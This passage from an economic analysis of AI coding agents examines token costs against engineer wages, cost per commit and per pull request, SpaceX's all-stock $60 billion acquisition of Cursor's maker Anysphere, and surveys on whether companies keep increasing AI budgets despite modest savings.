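| 20% | +17% | +6% | −23% |

At McKinsey's upper limit, even the average engineer's gain would not cover the cost of the AI. But few companies seem to be anywhere near that limit. Bain's *How Token Economics Will Change Opex* puts spending on tokens in software engineering at only about 1 to 2 percent of the cost of staff, although companies talk about reaching 20 to 30 percent. Bain counts only tokens, while McKinsey also counts computing and operations, so the share is somewhat higher on McKinsey's definition. If that share is still in the low single digits, AI bills can explain very few of the productivity falls in the May survey, even if every director took productivity to mean output per dollar.

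This could change. ITPro's *UK business leaders have a 'limited understanding' of AI usage costs* mentions a Gartner forecast that token costs could exceed developers' salaries by 2028. A company that spent as much on AI as on engineers would have to double its output to break even.

The formula compares using AI with not using it, but a director setting a budget also needs to know what additional tokens are worth. The best evidence comes from *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), which linked five weeks of token records to the commits of 404 JetBrains engineers. Engineers made about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens.

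Doubling AI spending to get 10 percent more commits can lower the total cost per commit, because wages are usually the larger cost. If AI spending rises from 2 to 4 percent of labor costs and commits rise by 10 percent, the total cost per commit falls by about 7 percent (1.04 ÷ 1.02 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.93). If AI spending rises from 20 to 40 percent, the cost per commit rises by about 6 percent. The cost per commit stays the same if AI spending starts at about 11 percent of labor costs.

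This calculation assumes that the extra tokens produced the extra commits. Agarwal and colleagues warn that they found only an association, since engineers choose how much to use agents and may use them more when they have more to do. Commits also don't measure all the work done with the tokens. In a separate survey at JetBrains, people in technical jobs evaluated agents, and in 89 percent of the evaluations they said they had also used the agents for tasks other than writing code, such as research and planning.

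Token spending is a poor measure of how much an individual engineer produces. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th, depending on the number of commits. A manager who rewarded the heaviest users would mostly be rewarding a habit, because the same engineers tended to spend the most every week. Some companies have done this anyway. Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Targets and competitions like these could push a company over budget without producing any more features.

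Some software vendors divide AI cost by pull requests and call the result a return on investment, which can make useful spending look wasteful. In one vendor's data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, the heaviest tenth of AI users merged nearly three times as many pull requests a week as the lightest tenth, at about 300 times the AI cost per pull request. If an engineer who costs $1,635 a week went from one pull request a week to three while the AI cost per pull request rose from $0.10 to $30, her total cost per pull request would fall from about $1,635 to $575. The heavy users in the vendor's data may have been better engineers to begin with, or had easier work, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to AI.

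The same reasoning applies to the software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests. Its AI spending rose at least 20-fold while pull requests roughly doubled. If AI spending rose exactly 20-fold and staff costs stayed the same, the combined cost of staff and AI per pull request fell, unless AI spending started at more than about 6 percent of the wage bill.

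### The $60 billion acquisition

Nearly all of the $61 billion is the price of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, signed a binding agreement on 16 June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion, according to Dina's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. In April it had obtained an option either to buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to Reuters' *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal* (2026).

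SpaceX bought Anysphere entirely with its own shares, so the deal was not $60 billion of new money for developing coding agents. SpaceX had listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange only days before signing, at a value of more than $2 trillion. Reuters put its market value at about $2.5 trillion before its shares rose on the day of the deal, so the price was about 2.4 percent of the company.

*SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the acquisition closed on 14 August, six weeks after the end of the half-year in which McKinsey counts it. McKinsey's total must therefore include deals that companies had agreed but not completed. With only completed deals, the total for the first half of 2026 would have been a little over $1 billion.

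Investment in companies other than Cursor seems to have stayed about level, although a little over $1 billion in six months is well below the pace of the $4.9 billion that ZeroUno gives for all of 2025. Cursor raised $2.3 billion in a single round in November 2025, and $3.3 billion in all before the acquisition, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Bn*. If McKinsey's total for 2025 includes Cursor's fundraising, other companies raised between $1.6 billion and $2.6 billion that year, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion per half-year.

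"The rest of the field" probably leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters calls the market leaders in coding agents, because $4.9 billion looks too small to include the money they raised in 2025. McKinsey more likely counted them under AI infrastructure and model architectures, a separate trend with $145 billion of investment that year. If so, the $61 billion isn't a good measure of investment in coding agents either.

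According to Chui and colleagues' methodology, the $61 billion also excludes what customers pay for coding agents, so a bank could cancel its Cursor contract without changing the total.

The price reflects one buyer's expectations about the future, and is weak evidence of whether teams that used agents in 2026 became more productive. It might partly reflect customers' satisfaction, since a buyer would presumably pay less for a product that customers were about to abandon, but SpaceX had other reasons to want Cursor. Its listing documents said that Cursor's data on how developers work could improve its own AI models, and xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff and trailed its competitors in coding. Because SpaceX's shares were valued so highly, it could also buy Anysphere by giving up only a small stake in itself.

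### Whether companies buy more despite poor results

Cursor's sales are better evidence of demand than its purchase price. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Cursor's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion in February to $3 billion by the end of April, and that more than 3,000 customers each pay at least $100,000 a year. But the growth could have come from new customers, or from satisfied ones using more tokens, so it doesn't show that companies with poor results kept buying.

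Most companies plan to spend more on AI in general. In McKinsey's FinOps survey, a majority expected their AI spending to grow by at least 25 percent over the next 12 months. Gartner surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026 and found that 85 percent of business function leaders planned to increase AI spending that year. Only 22 percent of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or put it first in their strategy. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 63 percent (85 − 22) planned to spend more without having reached that stage.

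Gartner describes this as investment that continues despite a lack of success. That is too harsh, because a company that hasn't scaled AI may simply have started recently, and a small trial that goes well is a good reason to spend more.

A Bain survey of 951 people is more relevant because it asked about results as well as plans. PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%* reports that 40 percent of the companies that tracked their spending had saved less than 10 percent from AI, and that 90 percent planned to raise their AI budgets. If the companies that tracked spending had the same plans as the rest, at least three-quarters of those with small savings planned to spend more. Even if the 10 percent not planning an increase all had small savings, they would make up only a quarter of that group.

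This is fairly good evidence that disappointing savings don't stop companies from buying AI. It isn't evidence that companies buy more after a loss, since a company that expected to save 20 percent and saved 8 has still saved money. The survey also covered all kinds of automation and AI. And a company can save nothing on software development but still get more software for the same money.

In Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing*, 44 percent of companies said they would fund generative and agentic AI with savings from earlier automation programs. Bain calls this a circular bet because those programs saved less than companies had expected. Companies that rely on these savings may have to cut spending on agents even if the agents work.

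Some companies are already economizing. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, and 29 percent said they struggled to understand their operating costs as they scaled AI. According to Consultancy.uk's article on the results, many firms have quietly begun to reconsider their AI plans. ITPro reports that Accenture has urged its staff to stop using AI for needless tasks. Mint reports that Microsoft told employees to move from Claude Code to its own GitHub Copilot by 30 June, though Microsoft had an obvious reason to prefer its own product regardless of cost.

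Companies can lower their AI bills without using less AI. Nearly six in ten executives in Capgemini's 2026 survey planned to use more *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. CNA reports that tokens from these models cost 87 percent less on average than tokens from closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT. If a company moved half of its tokens to open-weight models at that discount, its bill would fall by about 43 percent, and it could use roughly three-quarters more tokens before the bill returned to its old level. The saving would be smaller if the cheaper models failed more often and engineers spent longer checking and redoing the models' work.

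None of these surveys links a company's spending plans to the productivity of its own software teams. McKinsey could do so by asking the directors who reported a fall whether they plan to spend more on AI, and why. Some might sensibly spend more because they expect the fall to be temporary. Others, whose engineers spend their days repairing the agents' code, might spend more only because a competitor has.
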